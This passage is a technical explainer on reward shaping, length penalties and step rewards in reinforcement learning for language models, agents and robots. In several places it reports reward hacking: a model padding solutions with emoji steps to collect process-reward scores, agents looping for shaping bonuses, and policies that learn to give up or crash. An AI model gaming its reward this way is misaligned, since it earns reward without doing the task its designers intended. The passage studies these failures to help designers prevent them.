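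Aggarwal and Welleck's second reward, for a maximum length, also rewards only right answers. It multiplies the 1 for a right answer by 0.5 + α × (limit − length), with that factor limited to between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, the long attempt is optimal only when the prompt's limit is above about 4,300 tokens. At a limit of 3,000, a right answer of 3,000 tokens gets a reward of only 0.5.

Discounting works in nearly the same way. If a right answer of L tokens earns a reward of γ^(L−1), the reward is close to 1 − (1 − γ)L when γ is close to 1, so 1 − γ has the same role as c. In the example, the short attempt is optimal when γ is below about 0.99994. Ayoub and colleagues prove that when γ is close enough to 1, the optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest right answers on average. The required γ differs between questions, so a designer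 who uses one value for all of them needs the highest that any question requires.

They also describe a small step penalty as equivalent to discounting. This is roughly true for very small penalties, but a flat penalty also applies to wrong answers, so it can make giving up optimal, which discounting alone never does.

| Form | The short attempt is optimal when | Can giving up become optimal? |
|---|---|---|
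| flat | c > 0.00005 | yes |
| only above 16,384 tokens | the long attempt exceeds about 17,200 tokens | only for very long attempts |
| relative to other right answers | α > about 0.2 | no |
| flat, right answers only | c > 0.000053 | not while right answers earn more than 0 |
| discounting | γ < 0.99994 | no |

Many later methods adjust the penalty to the question. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one that penalizes long answers less and another that changes the penalty's strength during training according to the model's accuracy. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales the reward instead of subtracting a fixed penalty.

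### When the training method cancels the designer's choice of c

These limits assume that the training program maximises the reward as written. GRPO, a common method for language models, doesn't quite do so. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, as described in the first section, but then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

When every sampled answer is right, the rewards differ only by the length penalty. Arora and Zanette show that if these rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1, subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation gives the shortest answer a score of √3 ≈ 1.73, whatever α is. A penalty of 0.01 therefore pushes the model towards short answers as hard as one of 0.4. When they tried this normalisation, answers shortened rapidly and accuracy fell sharply. Their own method only subtracts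 the average.

A flat penalty has a worse version of the same fault when every sampled answer is wrong. The shortest wrong answer gets the highest score regardless of the size of c, so the model learns to fail faster on questions it can't yet solve. *DAPO* avoids both cases by discarding questions whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, a rule it introduced to make training more efficient. A designer who uses GRPO with a length penalty should either discard such questions or leave out the division by the standard deviation.

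### Penalties that saved tokens and penalties that cost accuracy

Arora and Zanette trained a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters for only 100 steps. With α = 0.1, its answers on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, shrank from about 4,000 to 2,800 tokens, and accuracy fell by 1 percentage point. With α = 0.2, its answers on the 2024 AIME shrank from about 14,000 to 9,000 tokens, and accuracy fell by 2 points, or 6 answers out of 300, which could be chance.

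Training without any penalty also shortened answers to both sets, so part of the saving came from the training itself. Compared with training at α = 0, the penalty of 0.2 saved 22% of tokens on the AIME and 77% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that need fewer tokens. Accuracy fell more at α = 0.4, which Arora and Zanette attribute to how quickly answers shrank.

*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports a much worse result with a flat penalty of 0.005 per token on a model with 1 billion parameters. The last column of the table applies the penalty to the reported GSM8K averages:

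| Training step | Accuracy | Average tokens | Accuracy − 0.005 × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

Accuracy fell by a third while the penalised return rose, so the training was working but the reward was wrong. With a penalty of 0.005 per token, saving two tokens raises the return as much as gaining one percentage point of accuracy. The model's accuracy fell by 18 points, but it used 49 fewer tokens, so its return increased. On a harder version of the test, its average return was negative throughout, so it would have scored better by ending every answer immediately.

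This result is better evidence against this particular penalty than for compressing reasoning in other ways, which is how *Selective Latent Thinking* presents it. A designer could have ruled out the penalty in advance by asking how many tokens a percentage point of accuracy is worth.

Penalties per reasoning step can do similar damage. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using six tests of mathematics, science and programming:

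| Training reward | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 42.3% | 9,988 | 26.7% | 12,571 |
| answer and step rewards | 45.7% | 6,613 | 32.5% | 8,027 |
| the same, with a static step penalty | 42.7% | 2,930 | 25.2% | 3,264 |
| the same, with an adaptive step penalty | 46.5% | 4,367 | 34.0% | 4,915 |

The static penalty saved the most tokens but lost nearly all the accuracy that training had gained. Accuracy fell by 2 points on MATH problems and by more than 7 on the AIME, as one would expect when easy and hard questions get the same penalty. The adaptive penalty saved a third of the tokens without lowering average accuracy.

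At a fixed budget, Aggarwal and Welleck's exact-length model was about 1 percentage point less accurate than the same model trained without length control, while their maximum-length model was as accurate as the one without length control. On mathematics problems, average lengths were within about 3% of the requested length. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a developer applying both rewards to its own reasoning model, with about 300 steps using the exact-length reward followed by about 100 using the maximum-length reward.

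#### Longer answers are not always more accurate

The example with two attempts assumes that extra tokens raise accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested this by training three small models with penalties of different kinds and strengths. In many settings, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, the best penalised version of a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. But for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, no penalty was as good as the best penalty or slightly better.

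The penalty behind these figures for the two models is

β × length × (share of the model's answers to this question that are right)

with a minimum for the last factor, so it is weakest on hard questions.

Nohara and colleagues also found that the most common answer among many samples kept getting more accurate with length, even where single answers got worse on average, because the longer responses gave answers that varied more but centred on a better one. A designer who plans to take a vote among several answers should therefore allow more tokens than one who uses the first answer. The best penalty strength varied between methods and models, and finding it took a series of training runs.

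Estimates of the 90% and 80% in the example should come from models trained or instructed to write at different lengths. Sorting one model's answers by length and comparing their accuracy is easier but can mislead. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 answers per problem and found that longer answers were more often wrong, and that most wrong answers had already gone wrong in their first fifth. An answer that starts badly may run long because the model is trying to recover, and cutting it short wouldn't make it right.

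### Penalties for turns and tool calls

Language models that work as agents alternate between writing and acting, for instance by running a command and reading the result, and each round is called a turn. A penalty per turn or per tool call works like a penalty per token, but there are far fewer turns or tool calls than tokens, so the limits on c are higher.

Suppose a programming agent fixes a bug correctly 80% of the time if it submits its first attempt, and 90% of the time if it makes four more calls to run tests and correct mistakes. A flat penalty must be below 0.1/4 = 0.025 per call, or the optimal policy skips the tests.

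Token and call penalties both count toward this allowance. If the four calls involve 2,000 extra tokens and each token has a penalty of 0.00003, the tokens use 0.06 of the 0.1. That leaves 0.04 for the four calls, so the penalty per call has to stay below 0.01. If only calls are penalized, the agent can also reduce the penalty by packing several commands into one call, which may save nothing and make mistakes harder to trace.

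Penalties must be much smaller for agents that seldom succeed. In the software-repair run described in the first section, about 5% of attempts passed any test, and each attempt used roughly ten commands. If a pass were worth 1, a flat penalty above 0.05/10 = 0.005 per command would make it optimal to submit nothing.

A designer can prevent this by penalising only successful attempts. Alternatively, as with the slow simulator, a failed episode can also receive the penalty for every call it didn't make, so that giving up early doesn't reduce the total penalty. Both remedies still favour the quicker of two successful attempts.

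### Collecting rewards with empty reasoning steps

A designer can also reward each reasoning step, so that the model gets feedback before the final answer. The rewards usually come from a process reward model, a second network that scores each step by whether the reasoning seems correct so far. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so adding them up lets the model increase its total reward by writing more steps.

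In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 5 for a right answer plus the score of each step. The original model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. Rewarding only right answers raised this to 30.6%, but adding the step scores lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the data, and it got worse after that.

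The model had learned to follow its solution with many steps that each contained only a single word or an emoji. In one example, these steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each, and the whole answer scored 146.42. At 0.12 per step, 42 of these steps add as much to the score as a correct answer.

A constant penalty per step is a poor way to stop a model from repeating steps, because the penalty has to exceed the score of any step the model might repeat. A repeated copy of a correct step can score 0.9 or more, and a penalty that large would give nearly every useful step a negative net score. Gao and colleagues found that some padded solutions still ranked above the correct one under their constant penalty.

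They propose two other remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0, so extra steps can never add reward, and steps that score below the threshold reduce it.

The second, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step gets no step reward, since the reward for the final answer already covers it, and the step before it keeps its full score. Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and the model inserts ten empty steps with a score of 0.12 before the last one:

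| Solution | Sum of the scores | Sum of the Delta rewards |
|---|---|---|
| four steps | 3.3 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7 + 0 = 0.9 |
| with ten empty steps | 4.5 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.58 + 0.12 + 0 = 0.9 |

The sum doesn't include the last step's score. Each score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the total is always the first step's score. From any later point before the last step, the remaining step rewards add up to the score of the step the model is about to write, so padding can't increase either sum.

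Delta resembles a potential-based term but isn't one, because its total depends on the first step, which the model being trained chooses, and not only on the question. A first step that the scoring model rates highly can earn at most 1 more than another, compared with 5 for a right answer. In principle, that is enough to outweigh up to 20 percentage points of accuracy.

With both remedies, accuracy reached 31.4%, less than a point above training on right answers alone. On the strongest 7-billion-parameter model Gao and colleagues tested, training with both raised accuracy only from 83.30% to 83.38% when the model always chose its most likely next token. The remedies clearly stopped the padding, but the evidence that step scores help is much weaker.

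*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result. It tested many kinds of step reward, including scores from another language model and rules that checked intermediate values, and none helped at any of three model sizes on two datasets. Rewards that seemed plausible for linear algebra also had to be quite different from those for logic.

*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards each step by the change in measured accuracy since the previous step, instead of using a scoring model's rating. An empty step gets no reward because it leaves accuracy unchanged, but most useful steps don't change accuracy noticeably either, so the reward becomes sparse again. The method therefore gives each step a reduced share of any accuracy change in the next few steps. If the decisive step also keeps its full reward, the changes no longer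 cancel when summed, and the model could again gain reward by adding empty steps just before a decisive one.

### Potential-based terms for language models

A potential-based term can't replace a length penalty because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the task reward doesn't depend on length, adding the term can't make a shorter answer optimal. *Length Value Model* (2026) makes this distinction for a network that predicts how much text remains. Using the prediction as a potential gives feedback on every token without rewarding answers for being short. If the designer wants shorter answers for their own sake, the length penalty belongs in the task reward.

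A potential-based shaping term also has no effect in training methods that compare only whole answers. With γ = 1, it adds the same amount, −Φ(question), to the total reward of every answer to a question, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels that amount. The term can help only if the method assigns credit to individual tokens or steps.

The same calculation can test learned shaping terms. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the invariance theorem for models trained on people's preferences, where a reward model scores the complete answer. If a shaping term gives two complete answers to the same prompt different totals, it isn't potential-based in the theorem's sense, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

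#### A web agent trained without the guarantee

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses potentials to train an agent that carries out tasks on websites. In their analysis, the most common failure was getting stuck midway, accounting for 42% to 49% of the failures of the models they examined.

Their method, MiRA, first has a large language model divide each task into subgoals, such as finding a page and then clicking a button. A second network learns to estimate progress from 0 to 1, based on the subgoals completed in successful attempts. With P for this estimate, the agent receives

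task reward + α × [P(next state) − P(current state)]

A 12-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 43.0% of 165 test tasks, up from 6.4% before any training. Much of that gain came from imitating demonstrations, which alone raised the score to 30.9%. The fairest comparison is with an earlier reinforcement learning method, which reached 35.1% with the same model.

Wang and colleagues write that practical methods, including MiRA, relax the guarantee of an unchanged optimal policy because the true potentials are unknown. But they later say that the progress estimate doesn't bias the optimal policy. The first statement is better supported, because the formula leaves out γ, the network keeps learning while the agent trains, and the potential doesn't return to 0 at the end of an episode.

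Failing to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode can matter most, because the agent then keeps its shaping reward even when it fails the task. Suppose completing the task earns 1 and each of its three subgoals earns α/3. A safe route always completes two subgoals but never the task, while a risky route completes the task 30% of the time and otherwise makes no progress. Without discounting, the safe route returns 0.67α and the risky one returns 0.3 × (1 + α) on average. Once α exceeds about 0.82, the optimal policy is to take the safe route, which never completes the task.

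Wang and colleagues argue that estimating each state's value with a separate network, trained only on final success, protects the goal. But that separation prevents part of the cancellation. In a proper potential-based scheme, the value estimates come to account for the later loss of the bonus. Here they don't, so of two actions with the same chance of success, the one that raises the progress estimate sooner gets more credit.

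None of this contradicts the measured improvement, and an agent that often gets stuck may benefit from a push towards the next subgoal. But if a MiRA agent learned to complete subgoals and stop, the designer couldn't assume that more training would fix it. The designer could restore the guarantee for the reward itself by including γ, setting the potential to 0 when the task ends, and using the old and new potentials in the order that Devlin and Kudenko's extension requires. The value estimates would also have to learn from the shaped reward.

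## Testing a reward function for distortion

A shaping term distorts a task if it makes a different policy optimal. A designer can find many distortions before training by calculating the reward for a few good and bad behaviours. The remaining checks need a trained agent.

### Comparing a few behaviours

Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a parcel across an aisle where forklifts drive. At each step it can wait at the edge or set off. The traffic has a gap 10% of the time. If the robot sets off in a gap, it always delivers the parcel on the fifth step. If it sets off in traffic, it has an 8% chance of a collision on its second step and otherwise delivers on the fifth. The task reward is +1 for a delivery and −1 for a collision, both of which end the episode, and γ is 0.99. To speed up learning, the designer is considering a step penalty of 0.01 or 0.02.

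The first check is to write down some plausible behaviours, including bad ones, and calculate their returns:

| Behaviour | Task reward only | c = 0.01 | c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sets off at once and delivers on step 5 | 0.961 | 0.912 | 0.863 |
| waits 10 steps for a gap and delivers on step 15 | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.589 |
| waits for a 200-step limit that counts as an ending | 0 | −0.866 | −1.732 |
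| stands still for ever | 0 | −1.000 | −2.000 |
| drives back and forth for ever | 0 | −1.000 | −2.000 |
| collides on step 2 | −0.990 | −1.010 | −1.030 |

At c = 0.02, a collision has a higher return than standing still. The opposite is true under the task reward, so the designer should reject that penalty. At c = 0.01, standing still has the higher return, but only by 0.01.

Driving back and forth is no better than standing still here. But if the robot also earned a progress bonus of 0.1 for every step towards the shelf and lost nothing for steps away, driving back and forth would return 4.03 at c = 0.01, compared with only 1.17 for the patient delivery.

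### Solving a small version exactly

A list of behaviours can leave out the one that matters, and the list above doesn't account for how likely a collision is. If the designer can write down a small model of the task, a computer can find the optimal policy without trial and error. The usual method, value iteration, starts by giving every state a value of 0. It then repeatedly updates each state's value to that of its best action, which is the expected sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state, until the values stop changing. The designer runs it once with the task reward alone and once with the shaping term added.

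The warehouse model is small enough to solve by hand. Let G be the value of setting off in a gap, which is 0.961 without a penalty and 0.912 at c = 0.01. The value W of waiting for a gap then satisfies

W = −c + 0.99 × (0.1 × G + 0.9 × W)

For a robot that is facing traffic, the two options are worth:

| Step penalty | Wait for a gap | Set off into traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.872 | 0.805 |
| 0.01 | 0.736 | 0.758 |

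The optimal policy changes once c exceeds about 0.0076, so the penalty of 0.01, which passed the first check, makes it optimal to drive into traffic.

The designer should compare the two optimal policies by their scores on the task reward alone, not action by action, because policies that choose different actions can still earn the same task reward. Here the difference matters, because the policy that is optimal at c = 0.01 earns 0.805 when it starts in traffic, while waiting earns 0.872.

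The small version also has to include the difficult cases. If gaps appeared only 5% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.799 without any step penalty, slightly less than the 0.805 for setting off into traffic, so discounting alone would make the robot set off. At γ = 0.999, waiting is clearly better again, worth 0.976 compared with 0.836 for setting off.

### Finding the success rate at which trying pays

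The third check asks how often an attempt has to succeed before the reward favours trying over doing nothing. The two are equally good at the success rate p for which

p × return of success + (1 − p) × return of failure = return of doing nothing

For a robot that either sets off at once or stands still for ever, the results are:

| Collision penalty | Step penalty | Trying is better if it succeeds more often than |
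|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.8% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| 970 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 970 | 0.01 | 99.8% |

With the original collision penalty and c = 0.01, the reward favours setting off even if 99 out of 100 attempts end in a collision. The task reward fails this check too, since it favours setting off even if nearly half of all attempts end in a collision, which no warehouse would accept. If the warehouse would accept a collision in one of every thousand attempts, the collision penalty has to be about 970.

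Even then, the step penalty doubles the acceptable collision rate to two in a thousand, because standing still now loses 1 instead of 0. But it no longer makes the robot drive into traffic. With a collision penalty of 970, waiting for a gap stays optimal for any c below about 8.6.

### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied checks like these to published research. They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten closely, asking the researchers for details missing from the papers. They could estimate returns for nine of the ten reward functions.

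Knox and colleagues first compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. In one of them, the car earned up to 5 for its speed and lost 0.1 at each step of a tenth of a second, and it lost 10 for a collision, so about two steps of driving made up for a crash. They estimated that crashing halfway returned 601.5 and staying parked returned −50.

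Both reward functions that passed included a step penalty. One was for crossing intersections where the car can't see all the traffic, and the other was for LeTS-Drive, a system that drives through crowds of pedestrians.

| | Intersections | LeTS-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Step penalty | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Return of a successful drive | 0.8 | −31.4 |
| Return of staying parked until the time limit | −1 | −120 |
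| Return of crashing halfway | −10.1 | about −2,342 |
| Driving is better if it succeeds more often than | 83.5% | 96.2% |
| Distance per collision at that rate | 0.11 km | 1.02 km |

(The paper prints −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Its success rate of 96.2% matches the full formula.)

At the intersections, the car gets +1 for arriving, so without the step penalty it would need to succeed 90.9% of the time. The penalty raises the acceptable crash rate from 9% to 17%. LeTS-Drive gives no reward for arriving, so only the step penalty makes driving better than staying parked. Without it, staying parked would return 0, while a successful drive would return about −1.8 because of a small penalty for accelerating and braking.

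None of the nine reward functions required the car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. A car could crash about 2,000 times as often as such a driver and still be acceptable under the strictest of them, LeTS-Drive's.

These are rough estimates. Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths and speeds, and they left out discounting, although nearly all the systems trained with it. One task was also a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. Still, a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. The LeTS-Drive result is more fragile because it depends on the two-minute time limit. Without that limit, a car that stayed parked for more than about 39 minutes would lose more reward than one that crashed.

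Knox and colleagues concluded that flaws in reward design were almost universal in this field. They were confident that 13 of the 19 publications had used shaping, including eight of the ten they examined closely. None of those eight separated the shaping term from the task reward or discussed whether it left the optimal policy unchanged. Their main recommendation is to define the two separately and report the return under both. They suspect that other fields have the same problems but have only anecdotal evidence.

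### Rewards that suit only one learning program

Designers often adjust a reward until the agent behaves well. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues did this. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% did the same. They then tested the consequences on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

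Thirty people with a background in reinforcement learning each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. Each reward was a set of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues then used value iteration to find the optimal policy under each submitted reward and compared that policy's score with the best possible score. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards passed. Only 47% also passed with food and water in opposite corners.

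One participant, for example, gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 for being neither. When the food was far away, the optimal policy under this reward was to stay at the water and never eat. The agent had a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the longest walk to the food, which took nine steps, while staying near the water earned 0.5 at almost every step. Most participants (83%) chose their rewards by judging how good each situation was. Far fewer considered how much reward the agent could collect by staying in one, which the first check in the warehouse example would have shown.

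Booth and colleagues also ran Q-learning with 5,196 reward functions and ranked them by the agent's score on the task. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order. Changing γ can affect both how well the agent learns and which policy is optimal, so either could explain the difference. Changing the learning rate can't change which policy is optimal, but the correlation between the rankings at two learning rates was still only 0.11. A correct reward can therefore work well with one set of settings but badly with another.

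They report that 15 of 22 participants had fitted their reward too closely to their own set-up. Each of the 15 had tried and dropped a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This share may be too high, because a reward only had to do better by 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or 4 steps out of 200 per episode. With several rewards and three algorithms, some differences of that size could arise by chance.

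Booth and colleagues suggest writing two versions of the reward, one that states the task and one that the designer can tune like any other setting of the learning program. The designer should judge the agent's success only by the first. Participants in their study might also have done better to use the plain task reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants added shaping.

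### What to record during training

The return in a training log usually includes the shaping term, so it can rise while the agent gets worse at the task. A designer should therefore periodically run test episodes without random exploration and score them on the task reward alone.

The log should also show how long each episode lasted and whether it ended in success, failure or a time-out, because different policies can have the same average episode length. In the warehouse, an average of about 14 steps could mean that the robot waits for gaps in the traffic, or that it usually sets off at once regardless of traffic and stands still until step 200 in just under 5% of episodes.

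A large gap between the shaped return and the task return is a useful warning. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote the shaping rewards for agents that had to find keys, open doors and reach goals on small grids. One of these rewards gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps forward earned as much as the maximum reward for reaching the goal. The agent walked in circles, collecting a high return but completing the task only about 5% of the time.

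Wang and colleagues look for this problem after a trial run of 500 episodes. Their program raises an alarm if the average shaped return is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%. If the return and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The language model then gets these warnings, together with the results and its earlier code, and writes a new reward. Average success rates over ten runs were:

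| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, large grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| Key and corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| Gap in a lava barrier | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

In the last two tasks, agents trained without shaping did best, so a designer who hadn't trained such agents for comparison would have mistaken the revised rewards for an improvement.

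The alarm contributed less to the improvement than the table suggests. When Wang and colleagues switched it off, success on the corridor task rose from 71% to 100%, though with only three runs each. Giving the language model a fixed list of common mistakes, without any alarms, produced much of the improvement. When the first attempt also had that list and a full description of the task, the benefit of revising was no longer statistically clear for any of three language models on two tasks. A high shaped return with few successes is a reason to watch some episodes, but it doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, because an agent making steady progress can show the same pattern early on.

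#### Varying the penalty and the discount factor

Training a few more agents with the per-step penalty c halved, doubled and set to 0 shows whether the result depends on the penalty. If the warehouse robot collides with traffic in 8% of its crossings at c = 0.01 but waits for gaps at c = 0.005, the optimal policy probably changes between those values. The designer should score every agent on the same task reward, without the penalty, because returns that include different penalties aren't comparable.

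The discount factor needs the same treatment, and a higher one doesn't always produce the behaviour the designer wants. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents that build patterns on a grid and often destroy them later by accident. The designers varied γ together with a penalty for side effects, and kept γ at 0.97 for the building task. If a pattern earns 1 when built and loses 1 when destroyed 20 steps later, building it returns 0.46 at γ = 0.97 but only 0.18 at γ = 0.99. With γ close to 1, an agent that expects to destroy its patterns gains little by building them.

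### Matching symptoms to causes

Different distortions produce different patterns in the log:

| Symptom | Likely cause in the reward | What to calculate or try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent quits or fails early | the step penalty makes any ending attractive | compare a quick failure with a slow success; lower c |
| It stands still | acting is penalised more than waiting, or γ is too low for the distance | compare one full successful attempt with standing still; raise γ |
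| It moves in loops | the agent can collect a bonus repeatedly | add up the shaping terms over one loop |
| It hurries and fails more often | c is too high or γ too low | divide the success it gives up by the steps it saves |
| It comes close to the goal but doesn't finish | every step pays, or finishing forfeits a bonus | compare finishing now with staying for ever |

When the agent does something odd, Knox and colleagues suggest that the designer take a recorded episode, change as little as possible to remove the unwanted behaviour, and estimate the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably encourages the behaviour.

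A programming error can produce the same symptoms. An agent may wait for the time limit because the program records time-outs as endings, in which case changing c won't help.

### Telling a wrong reward from a stuck learner

The table lists causes of bad behavior that come from the reward, but an agent can also behave badly because it hasn't found the optimal policy yet. More training or exploration is likely to help only in that case.

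DeepMind (2020) attributes loophole-seeking behaviour to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. This is true when the behaviour earns the most reward, but an agent can also behave similarly because it stopped searching for a better policy too soon.

A game with wolves and sheep may be an example. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* relays an account by Sdust, one of the game's designers. Over 20,000 rounds of training, the wolves became worse at catching sheep and ran into a boulder instead. Because of a penalty for elapsed time, they lost fewer points that way than by chasing the sheep and failing. This is an anecdote, and it compares hitting the boulder with a failed chase. A wolf that could catch the sheep might have scored higher than one that hit the boulder, in which case the optimal policy was still to hunt.

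To find out, the designer needs a policy that does the task properly. It can be a hand-written program, a recording of a person or the exact solution of a small version. The test has three steps:

1. Run the good policy and the trained one for the same number of episodes.
2. Score both with the complete training reward, including the shaping term, the discount factor and the values the program assigns at each kind of ending.
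3. If the trained policy scores higher, the reward favours the wrong behaviour. If the good policy scores higher, the learner has missed it.

The warehouse robot can fail in both ways. Suppose c is 0.01, the collision penalty is 1 and the trained robot drives into traffic. When it starts in traffic, its average return is 0.758, compared with 0.736 for one that waits, so the reward is at fault. This difference is small compared with the variation between episodes, so measuring it reliably would take several thousand episodes with each policy. If a model of the environment is available, calculating the returns is easier.

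Now suppose the designer raises the collision penalty to 970 and the robot never moves. Standing still returns −1 and the patient robot still returns 0.736, so this time the problem is in the learning, not the reward function. An untrained robot sets off regardless of traffic and collides in 7.2% of its attempts. Those attempts return about −68 on average, so the robot learns to stand still before it learns to recognise a gap in the traffic.

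Learners also got stuck in Vasan and colleagues' simulated arm task. With the small target, agents trained on the distance reward scored lower on that reward than agents trained with −1 per step, so they hadn't found the optimal policy for the distance reward.

If the good policy scores higher, it still may not be optimal, because a third behaviour might score higher still. A second test, which partly checks for this, is to start training from the good policy. If the agent abandons it for something worse at the task, the reward is the most likely cause, although unstable training can have the same effect. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' pedestrians abandoned a good policy when they stopped walking under the energy penalty, and the arithmetic in that case indicated that the reward was the cause.

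### Reducing the shaping term to zero

If a shaping term helps at first but changes the optimal policy, a designer can gradually reduce it to zero during training. The agent then learns from the task reward alone, so the optimal policy is again the intended one.

Knox and colleagues propose this for cars that learn to stand still. The designer first decides on a collision penalty that is right for the real world, starts training with a much smaller one and raises it as the car improves. They offer it as an argument and report no experiment, but the warehouse example shows why it could work. At c = 0.01, the largest collision penalty at which trying still beats standing still depends on how often the robot collides:

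| Share of attempts that end in a collision | Trying is better while the collision penalty is below |
|---|---|
| 7.2% | 26 |
| 1% | 192 |
| 0.1% | 1,930 |

An untrained robot would stop attempting the task at a collision penalty of 970, but it could start with a penalty of 20 and move to 150 once it collides in fewer than 1% of its attempts. Raising the penalty according to the measured collision rate is safer than following a fixed timetable, because a timetable would raise it too soon for a robot that learns more slowly than expected, and the robot would stop attempting the task.

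Reducing the shaping term corrects the reward but doesn't undo what the agent has learned. Suppose the collision penalty is 1 and the robot has learned to drive into traffic at c = 0.01. Once c falls below 0.0076, waiting is optimal again, but the robot can discover this only if it still waits occasionally. Many training programs reduce random exploration over time, so by then the robot may hardly ever wait.

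Removing the shaping can also leave the agent with nothing to learn from. If an agent has learned to walk in circles and the task rewards it only at the goal, every episode returns 0 once the bonus is gone. The reduction should therefore start only when test episodes regularly end in success, as with *AlphaCNOT*.

As with a changing potential, a program that learns from stored experience has to recalculate the old rewards at each reduction. A correct potential-based term doesn't need to be reduced at all. If the designer reduces it anyway, its weight w makes it a changing potential, so the term should be

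w_new × γΦ(next state) − w_old × Φ(current state)

Training should continue for some time after the shaping term reaches zero. If the task reward is still rising when the run ends, the run was too short. If the task reward has levelled off below that of a known good policy, the agent is stuck, and the designer can restart training from that policy or increase exploration.
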